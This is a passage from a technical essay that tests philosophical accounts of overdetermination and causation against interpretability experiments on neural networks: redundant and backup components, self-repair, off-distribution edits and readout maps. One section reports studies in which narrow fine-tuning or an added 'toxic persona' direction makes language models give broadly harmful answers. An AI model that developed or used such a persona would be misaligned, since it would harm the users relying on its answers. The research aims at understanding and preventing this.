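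But the remainder contains more than the other squares. Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for whether the latest move had just captured a disc. Subtracting this direction for a captured disc moved the predictions towards those for the board without the capture, and reduced errors from 1.686 to 0.486. Information about a disc's colour therefore exists in at least two forms. An edit along "mine" may leave the record of the capture in place, so the remainder that the experiment holds fixed can conflict with the new representation. Towards the end of a game, the network also appears to sometimes compute the legal moves before it has computed the whole board.

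### Removing and injecting a persona

More recent experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice or insecure code, can lead it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. One explanation is that the model has an internal representation of what kind of character is speaking, and that the fine-tuning changes it.

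Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this explanation on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 48 layers and 5,120 activations at each position. The model read the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Since the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf collected these differences in four unrelated domains, extracted the main directions, and fixed the resulting subspace before any of the fine-tuning it was meant to explain. Another language model judged the answers and counted them as misaligned if they scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

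| Intervention | Result with the persona subspace | Result with a random control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace throughout fine-tuning | Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Add it to a model that was never fine-tuned | Misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 45.4% | No misalignment |
| Remove it from a fine-tuned model as it writes | 36.0% of the misalignment disappeared | 1.6% more misalignment |

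The random control for removal had the same number of dimensions as were removed, and the control for addition had the same length as the vector added. Misalignment rose with the amount added, from 0.3 to 5.6, 19.8 and then 45.4 per cent, while at least 98 per cent of the answers remained coherent.

Nadaf describes the first two results as showing that the subspace is necessary and sufficient for broad misalignment. They differ from the two halves of Bennett's test, whose conditionals concern a particular effect, such as one answer from a model that already exists. Removing the subspace throughout fine-tuning also changes what the model learns, so the later layers end up with different weights. That experiment therefore shows how the model would have developed without the subspace.

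The third result is the relevant one for M-without-R, because it keeps the fine-tuned weights and removes the representation while the model writes. Only about a third of the misalignment disappeared (95 per cent confidence interval 16.6 to 51.9 per cent), so in many cases the behaviour survived without the subspace. Misalignment may have other routes to the output, or removal at this stage may be a weaker operation, and Nadaf's measurements don't distinguish between the two. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) warns that redundancy is common in neural networks, so disabling one component at a time can miss real causes.

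The controls are better than in many such experiments, but they leave two gaps. Nadaf did not run a random control that matched how much of the activations the persona subspace accounts for. The removal also had a severe side effect: the model stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was being trained to give. The ordinary fine-tuned model scored 0.902 for following that training, and the edited one scored zero. The edit may have removed the ability to portray any bad character, rather than misalignment in particular, so by Harding's standard we can't assume that it preserved everything else. Nadaf did check whether the result depended on the subspace's partial overlap with a direction associated with the model's usual assistant persona. When Nadaf repeated the removal with that overlap taken out, misalignment was still 0.0 per cent.

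Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had reported related results for GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation pattern as a combination of a few directions from a very large collection. Out of 2.1 million directions, they took the 1,000 whose use had increased most after fine-tuning and added each one to the original model. Ten had a particularly strong effect on misalignment. Adding the strongest, which they call a "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned versions better behaved. They added or subtracted as much as they could while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10 per cent.

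The OpenAI researchers found their directions by looking at misaligned models and kept those that worked, whereas Nadaf fixed the subspace first. Nadaf's design therefore gives better evidence that the representation existed before the fine-tuning. The OpenAI experiments cover more kinds of fine-tuning, and the same directions worked across several misaligned models.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) applied the OpenAI method to four open models. Adding one direction to Gemma 3 27B made 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning. Subtracting directions from misaligned models could reduce the rate to about 1 per cent. Only 20 per cent of the candidate directions induced misalignment. In the three models with a random baseline, candidates reached average misalignment rates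 of 2.2 to 4.6 per cent at their best setting, while random directions from the same pool reached at most 0.2 per cent.

They also found that the directions best at causing misalignment were not always good at removing it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the strongest direction failed to restore good behaviour across the different kinds of fine-tuning. Adding a direction shows that it can produce misalignment, but the fine-tuned model may be misaligned for another reason. In Bennett's terms, this is a reason not to take success at one kind of edit as evidence that the representation caused the original behaviour.

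Subtracting a direction also differs from erasing it because subtraction can continue past zero into negative values. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a smaller model away from the persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent. They suggest that training compensated for the negative value. A report of "removing" a representation therefore needs to include the formula used.

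### Keeping the representation and changing its realiser

Most of these experiments change a representation and look for a change in behaviour. They don't show whether the behaviour would survive a change of realiser, so they leave R-without-A untested. Every successful edit in the Othello experiments is compatible with a network that predicts D3 only when the board representation comes with one particular remainder.

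The closest experiment to the missing test adds the persona subspace to a model that was never fine-tuned. The representation then occurs with a different remainder, and the model becomes misaligned. But this model's weights also differ from the fine-tuned model's, and the addition produced more misalignment than fine-tuning did, so the amount added probably wasn't the amount in the fine-tuned model. The result shows that the subspace can produce misalignment in another setting, but not that it would do so at the value it has in the fine-tuned model.

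For Othello-GPT, a better test would start with one game in which the network predicts D3 and another in which it does not. The experimenter would run the second game, insert the first game's board representation at every layer where the board is readable, and leave the other dimensions as the second game set them. Inserting only "D3 is empty" would not be enough, since an empty square is not always a legal move. The same player should be to move in both games, since the directions stand for "mine" and "yours". If the network then predicted D3 across many such pairs, R-without-A would be true for a wide range of realisers.

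A test of the persona subspace could use a single fine-tuned model and two questions, one that it answers harmfully and one that it usually doesn't. Nadaf's fine-tuned model would provide such pairs, because its rate of misalignment varied from zero on some questions to nearly half on others. The experimenter would record the average values in the subspace during the harmful answers and insert them while the model answered the other question. The behaviour would have to be defined as giving a misaligned answer, because different questions call for different words. If the second question now drew misaligned answers about as often as the first, the behaviour would have survived a new realiser. If the answers stayed harmless, the subspace would be only part of what produced the harmful answers, and the rest would have to be in the activations outside it, which changed with the question.

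## Components that duplicate or replace one another

Two separate parts of a network resemble the two shooters in a firing squad much more closely than a representation and its realiser do. With a fixed readout map, the realiser cannot occur without the representation, but an experimenter can remove either of two units and leave the other in place. The "if" part of each of Bennett's conditionals then describes a possible situation, so the test applies as it does to the shooters.

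*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. The input x is 0 or 1, two internal units a and b each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. An output unit could compute this as

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b)

Suppose that x = 1, and that removing a unit means setting it to 0:

| Run | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
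| b removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing one unit at a time creates the two situations described in Bennett's conditionals. The output still occurs each time, so both conditionals are non-vacuously true. Each unit was active in the original run and was enough for the output, so this is a clear case of overdetermination.

The same network also represents that the input is 1. The patterns (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0) all realise that representation, if we classify patterns by how the output unit responds to them. Duplicate units are not evidence that the representation and the pattern (1, 1) are competing causes, because the pattern guarantees the representation. But they do make R-without-A easier to satisfy, because removing one unit changes the pattern and leaves the representation in place.

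### Why single removals miss duplicates

Researchers usually look for the causes of a behaviour by ablation, replacing a component's output with zero, an average or its value on another input. If the behaviour doesn't change, they rule out the component as a cause. This method would wrongly rule out both units in the table above. Aaron Mueller, in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the mistake to the simplest counterfactual theory of causation, which also wrongly implies that no individual shooter in the firing squad caused the death.

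Components may duplicate one another only partly. For example, two neurons might each push a later neuron close to its maximum, so that removing either makes only a small difference. Researchers often keep only components whose effect exceeds some threshold, so they could miss both neurons. Mueller argues that even a few missed causes in a large search can matter, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the search would miss those kinds more often.

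When two components, a and b, duplicate each other, a greedy search finds only one of them because it leaves each discarded component out while testing the next. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes how this happens. Removing a doesn't change the output, so the search discards it. Removing b then does change the output, so the search keeps b. If it had tested b first, it would have kept a. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), small differences in the inputs can change which components the search keeps, so one mechanism can yield several different circuits, or sets of components that appear to carry out the task.

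Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between a and b, since the circuits containing only a or only b are equally small and both match the network's output on every input. But each responds differently from the full network to further interventions. With a set to 0, for example, the full network still outputs 1, while the circuit containing only a outputs 0.

Another method starts with both units off and restores them one at a time. Restoring either brings the output back, so this method finds both. Mueller recommends using it alongside removal. With only two units, restoring a produces the same run as removing b, but the researcher compares that run with the one where both units are off instead of the one where both are on. In a larger network, restoring one component while everything else is off is a much harsher test, because a component that depends on others will have no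 effect.

Finding duplicates by removal alone requires removing components in sets. A network with n components has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ subsets. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 144 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. These form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Testing every pair would still miss three copies of the same component, since removing any two leaves the third.

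Researchers also use "redundancy" for cases that don't fit this pattern. In the two-unit network, removing either unit alone does no damage but removing both does, so the joint damage exceeds the sum of the separate effects. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) found the reverse in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells. Removing features together had less effect than their separate effects would predict, with ratios of 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples. This is closer to two people pushing a stalled car, where once one stops, it makes little difference if the other stops too.

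### Backups and self-repair

Some components become active only when another one fails. Keep the same output unit, but change the rule for b:

b = max(0, x − a)

While a copies the input, b stays at 0. If an experimenter sets a to 0, b rises to 1 and the output stays at 1. All four runs end with the same outputs as before. So if the candidate causes are the two components working as designed, both conditionals are true, even though b, like Billy's late rock, contributed nothing to the original output. Philosophers call this preemption, where one cause produces the effect and stops another that would otherwise have produced it.

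*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes what looks like preemption in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and three primary attention heads help supply the name. The model scores the correct name 2.57 higher than the wrong one, and removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the primary and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

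In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model compensate for one another. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. When they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer often raised the original answer's score more than it had before. Some late layers of another type, which normally lower the score of the model's preferred word, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables units during training and had earlier been proposed as an explanation for such compensation.

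Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary training text. They compared how much a head directly added to the score of the correct next word with how much the score fell when they replaced the head's output. If the head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up the other 0.3. This self-repair occurred in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete but sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, and it varied greatly from one word to the next. Possibly 30 per cent of the self-repair involved no backup component and came from a step that rescales the activations before the output, which amplifies whatever remains.

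Backups are easier to find than simultaneous duplicates once a researcher knows the primary component. Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each candidate twice, once with the primary heads present and once without them, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. This takes two evaluations per candidate and two shared ones, or 284 for the 141 other heads in GPT-2 small. Their score ranks a documented backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best established score that uses only the intact model. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component until the primary one is removed. Mueller suggests that ordinary ablation would at least find the primary component, but a perfect backup would also mask the effect of removing that component.

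Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that these components are dormant. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false and identified one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. Instead of simply removing this core signal, they changed it by degrees. A component that switches on in an emergency should stay level and then rise. Most components instead changed roughly in a straight line:

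E = own + γλ

Here E is a component's contribution to the verdict, λ is the strength of the core signal (1 in the normal run, 0 with the signal removed and −1 with it reversed), and "own" is the contribution when λ is 0. Of 81 components that the core could affect, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights. On their account, a component that appears to switch on as a backup was already opposing the core signal, and its opposition weakens as the signal weakens.

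They also tested ten of the heads involved in the "Mary" task, and the seven that fitted the rule were all counterweights. This doesn't contradict Gong's measurements, because Gong's score measures the size of a head's effect but not its direction, so an idle head and one that weakly opposed the answer could both score highly. But Ahmad's main experiments cover one true-or-false task at a single answer position, and although the straight line fits well, other smooth curves would also fit.

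Counterweights create a further way to pass Bennett's test. Suppose that a = 3, a second component computes w = 1 − a, the output is a + w, and the behaviour is a positive output:

| Run | a | w | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| a removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| w removed | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The behaviour occurs unless both components are missing, exactly as with the firing squad. In the original run, however, w was pushing against it.

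### Rerunning the model

Components that duplicate or replace one another are a problem for a proposal by Yetman. Suppose that a house burns down after a grease fire and a simultaneous lightning strike. With a time machine, one could prevent only the grease fire, then only the lightning, and see whether the house still burned down. If it did both times, according to Yetman, the two causes overdetermined its destruction. Researchers can do the equivalent with a model by rerunning it on the same input and removing one candidate cause each time.

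The two reruns check only Bennett's conditionals, so they can't rule out that an arsonist burned the house both times. In *Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System*, Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia (2025) add the remaining run of a two-by-two design, with both candidates removed, and require the effect to disappear. This excludes the arsonist but not backups, which they intend to allow because they use "overdetermination" broadly enough to include preemption.

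Sarmiento and colleagues separate duplicates from backups by checking whether each candidate's path to the effect was complete in the original run. They distinguish early preemption, in which one process interrupts another, from late preemption, in which the effect cuts the second process off, as when one forest fire destroys a house just before another arrives. Late preemption cannot happen within a single pass through a feedforward network, because the output doesn't affect the units that produced it. The check for a network is therefore whether the second component was active in the original run and in which direction it pushed the output. Yetman's proposal needs the run with both candidates removed and a record of the original activations.

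Yetman's claim that overdetermination is ubiquitous in neural networks depends on the broader use of the word. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, only preemption and general redundancy. When several components promote the same output, their effects often add up, so removing one still makes a measurable difference. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that more than one group of neurons can be sufficient for a behaviour, and describes earlier work in which a language model had a very sparse circuit with no indispensable connection. These results make true duplicates more likely, but they don't establish that two groups were each doing enough to produce the behaviour in the same unmodified run.

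### Duplicates that fail the test

The test can also miss real overdetermination. In Aimar's example, two women shoot a victim simultaneously, but a device would have raised bullet-proof glass if the first woman had not fired.

The victim would still have died if only the first woman had fired, but if only the second had fired, the glass would have stopped her bullet. The conditional about the second woman is therefore false, and by Bennett's condition the death is not overdetermined. In fact both women fired and the device never did anything. Aimar argues that the death is clearly overdetermined, since there are two distinct causes and two separate transfers of energy, as in an ordinary firing squad.

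A network can have the same structure. Let a and b copy the input again, let o combine them as before, and add a guard unit g that responds when a is missing:

o = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b)

g = max(0, x − a)

y = max(0, o − g)

With x = 1, both copies are active, the guard is 0 and the output is 1. Removing b changes nothing. Removing a raises the guard to 1, which cancels the signal from b, and the output falls to 0. The pair fails Bennett's test even though a and b behave in the original run exactly as they do in the network without a guard.

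Rushing and Nanda describe a possible real counterpart, which they call downstream breakage. A head might directly add 0.5 to a score, but removing it might lower the score by 0.8 because later components then perform worse. They didn't study these cases further, so it is unclear how often breakage hides a duplicate.

### Holding the rest of the network fixed

The guard causes trouble only because it can react, and definitions of causation based on structural equations offer a way to prevent that reaction. A structural model gives each variable an equation that computes it from others, and an intervention replaces one of these equations with a constant. McGrath and colleagues point out that a neural network already has this form. They suggest that the theory of actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular event, may help determine whether a primary component or its backup is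 responsible for an output.

Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, sets out a definition by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. A set of variables X is a cause of an event that actually occurred if:

- changing X to some other values would prevent the event, possibly while holding some other variables at their actual values; and
- no smaller set taken from X meets that requirement.

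Each variable in X then counts as part of a cause. With the two duplicates, changing one unit does not change the output but changing both does, so each is part of a cause. With the backup, if we hold b at its actual value of 0 and remove a, the output disappears, so a is a cause by itself and b is not part of one. Both results seem right.

Halpern's definition gives the wrong result when there is a guard, because it permits us to hold the guard fixed but doesn't require it. Removing a and letting the guard react is enough to prevent the output, so a is a cause by itself. The set containing a and b is then larger than necessary, and b is not part of a cause.

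Dyrkolbotn finds a similar problem in a poisoning. Julie gives Bob a full lethal dose while Jane gives him half of one. If Julie could have given half a dose but no less, Halpern's definition counts both women as contributing to his death. If she could also have given nothing, it counts only Julie. Jane's status depends on what Julie might have done instead. Dyrkolbotn proposes treating a possible cause as preempted only when there is independent evidence of preemption. There is no such evidence about b in the guard network, where b's signal reached the next unit unhindered.

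The result of a test also depends on what researchers put in place of a component's value. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that replacing neurons' values with zero and replacing them with values from other inputs gave completely different results for the same neurons. One reason methods can differ, according to Ahmad and colleagues, is that the same replacement value removes a different amount of signal on each prompt and may even reverse it.

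A more direct repair is to add the requirement to Bennett's conditionals. We would then ask whether the behaviour would have occurred with one candidate removed and the other candidate, along with any guard, held at its original value:

| Network | b removed | a removed, b and g free to respond | a removed, b and g held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Primary and backup | 1 | 1 | 0 |
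| Duplicates with a guard | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the original values are held, both pairs of duplicates pass the test and the backup fails. Gong and colleagues ran a comparable experiment on GPT-2 small. They removed the primary heads and held the backups they had found at their original outputs, and the margin for the correct name dropped sharply. The original outputs of these backups were therefore not enough to replace the primary heads.

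The repair depends on which components we hold at their original values. If we had also held o in the guard network, the output would have stayed at 1 whatever happened to a and b. This problem would be serious in a deep network. McGrath and colleagues measured direct effects by holding everything else at its original value, and found that early layers have almost no direct effect even when removing them has a large total effect. If we held everything else, the behaviour would therefore survive the loss of almost any early component, and nearly every pair of early components would pass the test.

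So we have to hold g fixed and leave o free, although both lie between a and the output. This is because a produces the output through o, while g only reacts to a's absence. That is a judgement about how the network causes its behaviour, and we can't get it automatically by rerunning the model again. Bennett can accept the need for this judgement because her test takes the causes as given, but a researcher who hopes to discover the causes by rerunning the model cannot assume it at the start.

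## How tight coupling defeats the test

Coupling is the degree to which two things cannot vary separately. It is tighter between a representation and its activations than between two duplicate units. Some pairs can never vary separately, while others do so only rarely on ordinary inputs, or only under an artificial edit. More data can help when separation is rare, but not when it is impossible. A result can also depend on a readout map that the researcher could have chosen differently.

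### Coupling by necessity

With a fixed readout map, the activation pattern guarantees the representation, so A-without-R is vacuous. R-without-A can still have an answer, as it does in the hand-built equality network, where (1, 0) and (0, 1) both realise "differ". Two conditional entropies measure how far the coupling runs in each direction:

- H(R | A) is the uncertainty about the representation that remains once we know the activation pattern.
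- H(A | R) is the uncertainty about the activation pattern that remains once we know the representation.

A fixed readout map makes H(R | A) zero, but H(A | R) is zero only if each representation has a single realiser. If the equality network's 16 ordinary inputs are equally likely, "same" always comes with (0, 0), which leaves no uncertainty about A, while "differ" comes with (1, 0) or (0, 1) equally often, which leaves 1 bit. Each representation occurs half the time, so H(A | R) is 0.5 bits. Because this figure averages two different values, it is better to give one for each representation.

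When both entropies are zero, the coupling is one-to-one, and both halves of the test are vacuous if we consider only patterns that inputs can produce. Bennett's condition still rules out overdetermination, but it would do so whether the representation caused the behaviour, the activations did, or the two were the same state. The test therefore gives no reason to attribute the behaviour to either the representation or the activations.

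The restriction to patterns that inputs can produce is essential because an experimenter can put any numbers into two units. Under the partial map in *Causal Abstraction*, which covers only those patterns, R-without-A is vacuous for "same". The equality rule covers every pattern. On the input (0, 0, 1, 0), the first pair is (0, 0) and the output is 0.01. Setting both units to 0.001 or to 2 keeps them equal, but the output is about 0.006 in the first case and 0 in the second. On Lewis's rule the smaller change counts, so the conditional is true. But the network's ordinary operation gives no reason to think that either pattern represents "same".

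One-to-one coupling is less likely in a large language model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) shows that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random initial weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations in every layer, and cites evidence that this is approximately true in practice. If so, a representation that many inputs share has many realisers. But H(A | R) is then a poor measure, because activation patterns that differ only in an irrelevant decimal place still count as different. Measuring H(R | M) and H(M | R) for a chosen feature M of the remainder is more useful.

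### Coupling in the data

Suppose that a language model reads 10,000 film reviews. The representation is "this review is favourable", and the feature of the remainder is "this film is a comedy". If the two agree on 99.9 per cent of the reviews, only 10 reviews separate them. The table shows two ways in which those 10 could be distributed:

| | Evenly divided | All on one side |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable, comedy | 4,995 | 4,990 |
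| Favourable, not a comedy (R without M) | 5 | 10 |
| Unfavourable, comedy (M without R) | 5 | 0 |
| Unfavourable, not a comedy | 4,995 | 5,000 |
| H(R \| M) | 0.0114 bits | 0.0104 bits |
| H(M \| R) | 0.0114 bits | 0.0104 bits |

Both entropies would be about 1 bit if the features were independent, so the coupling is very tight in both columns. The entropies are nearly the same in the two columns, but the second column contains no review that could test M-without-R, so the number of natural inputs in each cell of the two-by-two design is worth reporting as well.

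Five reviews support only a weak general claim. If a behaviour occurs in all n independent cases, the 95 per cent upper limit on its true failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 45 per cent for five cases and 26 per cent for ten. Getting it down to 1 per cent takes about 300 cases, and at five cases per 10,000 reviews, a researcher would need 600,000 reviews to find them. Copying the five reviews wouldn't help, because the copies are not independent.

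Interchange interventions can solve this problem only if the researcher first finds the right representation. They can combine the representation from any review with the remainder from any other, which gives almost 100 million ordered pairs. But a probe that actually detects comedies would be 99.9 per cent accurate as a probe for favourable reviews. Editing along its direction would change the feature that was supposed to stay fixed, and using more pairs would repeat the mistake. Only the ten reviews in which the two features differ could reveal it.

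Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Position*, arguing that we can't test whether sentiment and topic vary independently without cases in which one changes and the other does not. They use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available observations and interventions cannot distinguish.

They also discuss the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from pairs of samples in which some concepts have changed. Under its assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together, it will not recover either one separately. For the film reviews, the solution is to find or write more reviews that separate the features, such as unfavourable reviews of comedies, but no such solution exists when the activation pattern guarantees the representation.

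### States that no input produces

An edit can separate a representation from the remainder even when no natural input does, but the resulting state may be one that the network never otherwise enters. In the equality network, take the input (1, 0, 0, 0) again. We want to remove "the first two inputs differ" while keeping the second pair at (0, 0), so we make the first two units equal:

| First pair of units | Under the equality rule | Does any input produce it? | y |
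|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the actual run | Differ | Yes | 0.01 |
| (0, 0) | Same | Yes | 0 |
| (5, 5) | Same | No | 0.1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | Same | No | 0.01 |

With (5, 5), the next layer receives a sum of 10, and the output is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. The network still classifies the relations as not matching, so the behaviour persists without the representation. With (0, 0), the behaviour stops. M-without-R is therefore true for the first edit and false for the second, although the network and the input are the same.

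Choosing the smallest edit makes this problem worse. The distance from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) is 0.71, while the distance to (0, 0) is 1. A procedure that makes the smallest change needed to reach "same" would therefore choose (0.5, 0.5), which no input produces. The output would not change, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the network didn't use the representation.

The error comes from the equality rule. The next layer uses the sum of the two units, and the rule "same if the sum is 0" agrees with the equality rule on every pattern that an input can produce. Under the sum rule, (5, 5) and (0.5, 0.5) still count as "differ", so those edits never removed the representation. The partial map in *Causal Abstraction* assigns them no value, so under that map they test nothing. Only (0, 0) counts as "same" under both rules and the partial map.

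### How edits activate unused pathways

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found that common editing methods often shift activations away from their natural distribution. They examined three methods: adding the average difference between two groups of patterns, replacing a pattern with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and swapping learned directions between inputs. All three caused a shift, measured by earth mover's distance, the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another.

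Some of this divergence is harmless. An edit may move the pattern in a direction that later layers ignore, or it may combine values that never occur together without crossing any boundary that matters to the output. Suppose a coordinate is usually 2 for one kind of input and 7 for another, but later layers use only its sign. Swapping those values creates a new combination, but the sign is still positive, so the behaviour stays the same. Grant and colleagues stress that whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

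A small network that they constructed shows how an edit can give the expected answer for the wrong reason. The network has four units followed by three hidden units, and it answers "yes" if the hidden units have a positive sum. The average "yes" pattern minus the average "no" pattern is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to each "no" pattern gives:

| Pattern | Hidden units | Answer |
|---|---|---|
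| Ordinary "yes": (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | Yes |
| Ordinary "yes": (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | Yes |
| Ordinary "no": (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | No |
| Ordinary "no": (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | No |
| First "no" after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | Yes |
| Second "no" after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | Yes |

Both edits change the answer to "yes", but the first does so through the third hidden unit, which is inactive on every ordinary pattern. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. The first edit created a new way of producing the answer, but a researcher who looked only at the answer might wrongly conclude that the "yes" representation had produced its usual effect with a new realiser, and so that R-without-A was true.

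They propose checking this by moving the edited pattern to the nearest point between the ordinary "yes" patterns. This deactivates the third unit and returns the answer to "no", which they take to confirm that the divergence caused the effect. The check is less decisive than it looks, because the nearest point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is not an ordinary pattern either. Moving the second edited pattern there also reverses its answer, although that edit worked through an ordinary unit. Checking which units become active is more informative here.

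An edit can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third possible answer and a number supplied by the context. After the first edit, the network answers "yes" when that number is below 0.75 and gives the third answer when it is above 0.75. Without the edit, it gives the third answer only when the number exceeds 1.25, so a test using only numbers below 0.75 would miss the change. Checking every context is infeasible, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing edits in several and reporting any divergence that affects later layers.

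An off-distribution state does not always give a misleading result. For example, Othello-GPT's accuracy on unreachable boards is hard to attribute to an unrelated hidden pathway.

### Keeping edits close to natural states

Grant and colleagues also tried to make edits diverge less. For each edited pattern ĥ, they averaged natural patterns that had the variable values the edit was meant to produce. Call that average h*. They then added a penalty for differing from it:

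L = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

The first term penalises distance, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. On a Llama-based language model, giving this penalty a small weight reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy.

A modified version applies the penalty only to the directions that carry the variables being tested. On artificial data with ten classes, two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise, it reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007 compared with a search trained only on behaviour, and raised accuracy from 99.7 to 99.88 per cent. It also performed better when the directions were found using one group of classes and tested on another. In a regression, divergence during training accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy on the new group.

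These results come from simple artificial tasks, and the penalty discourages both harmless and harmful divergence. Grant and colleagues note that hidden pathways may still become active when divergence is reduced, and that they have no general method for identifying harmful cases. The penalty also requires natural patterns with the desired combination of values. It could use the five favourable reviews of films other than comedies, but would have nothing to average for a combination that never occurs.

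### Choosing the readout map to fit the result

A researcher who can choose any readout map can make the test give the result they want. Suppose we define R as "being in any state that leads to the actual output". Keeping R then preserves the behaviour by definition, and removing R stops it. R-without-A is true whenever another state also leads to that output, whatever the network is doing.

Sutter and colleagues prove a much more general result of this kind. They replaced the rotation in distributed alignment search with any invertible map φ, however complicated. They prove that some such map will align any algorithm for a task perfectly with any network, provided that:

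- the possible inputs can be put in a list, as strings of text can;
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer;
- every layer has some pattern that would produce each possible output;
- the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the network's layers; and
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the second condition means that no information about the input is lost, so a sufficiently flexible map can determine which inputs a swap has combined. The third means that the map can then send the combination to a pattern that produces whatever output the algorithm requires. The map may therefore perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

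Their experiments show that this problem also arises in practice. They trained a network with three layers of 16 units on the equality task and tried to align it with several algorithms. With linear maps, accuracy fell in the third layer for the algorithms that compute whether pairs are equal, which suggested that the relevant variables were easier to find in earlier layers. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. Even a network with random weights reached over 80 per cent. One algorithm, which copies the first object and computes the answer from it, stayed near 50 per cent with every map, apparently because the maps were not powerful enough.

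They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm determines whether the first or second name is repeated and outputs the other. Nonlinear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size, which could not do the task at all. The problem therefore extends beyond their theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

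They call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Restricting the map to linear functions risks missing information that the network stores non-linearly, but allowing any function makes a successful alignment uninformative. They recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to expect linear representations. Otherwise, they recommend balancing a map's accuracy against its complexity, though they know of no principled way to do so. Linear maps are not entirely reliable either, since they sometimes achieved higher accuracy than the network itself.

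Generalisation provides a better check. The nonlinear maps failed on test sentences that used different names from the training sentences. This suggests the maps had learned facts about particular names instead of finding a variable the model used for all of them.

Geiger and colleagues are less troubled by the theorem. They argue that even a complicated map shows how to control the network in terms of the algorithm, and that control is much of what we want from a causal explanation, so they are inclined to say that the network implements the algorithm. But they agree that such a map may be useless for predicting behaviour on new inputs. For example, a child who compares pairs of shapes and faces by a general method should also be able to compare arrows, and an explanation that covers only the original pictures leaves out that ability.

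Their position works better for engineering than for Bennett's test, which concerns the causes of the original behaviour. A map can give us control by creating a causal route that the original run did not use.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even with much simpler readout maps, the evidence may fit many incompatible explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. With two hidden layers of three units, the network was small enough to list every circuit in it.

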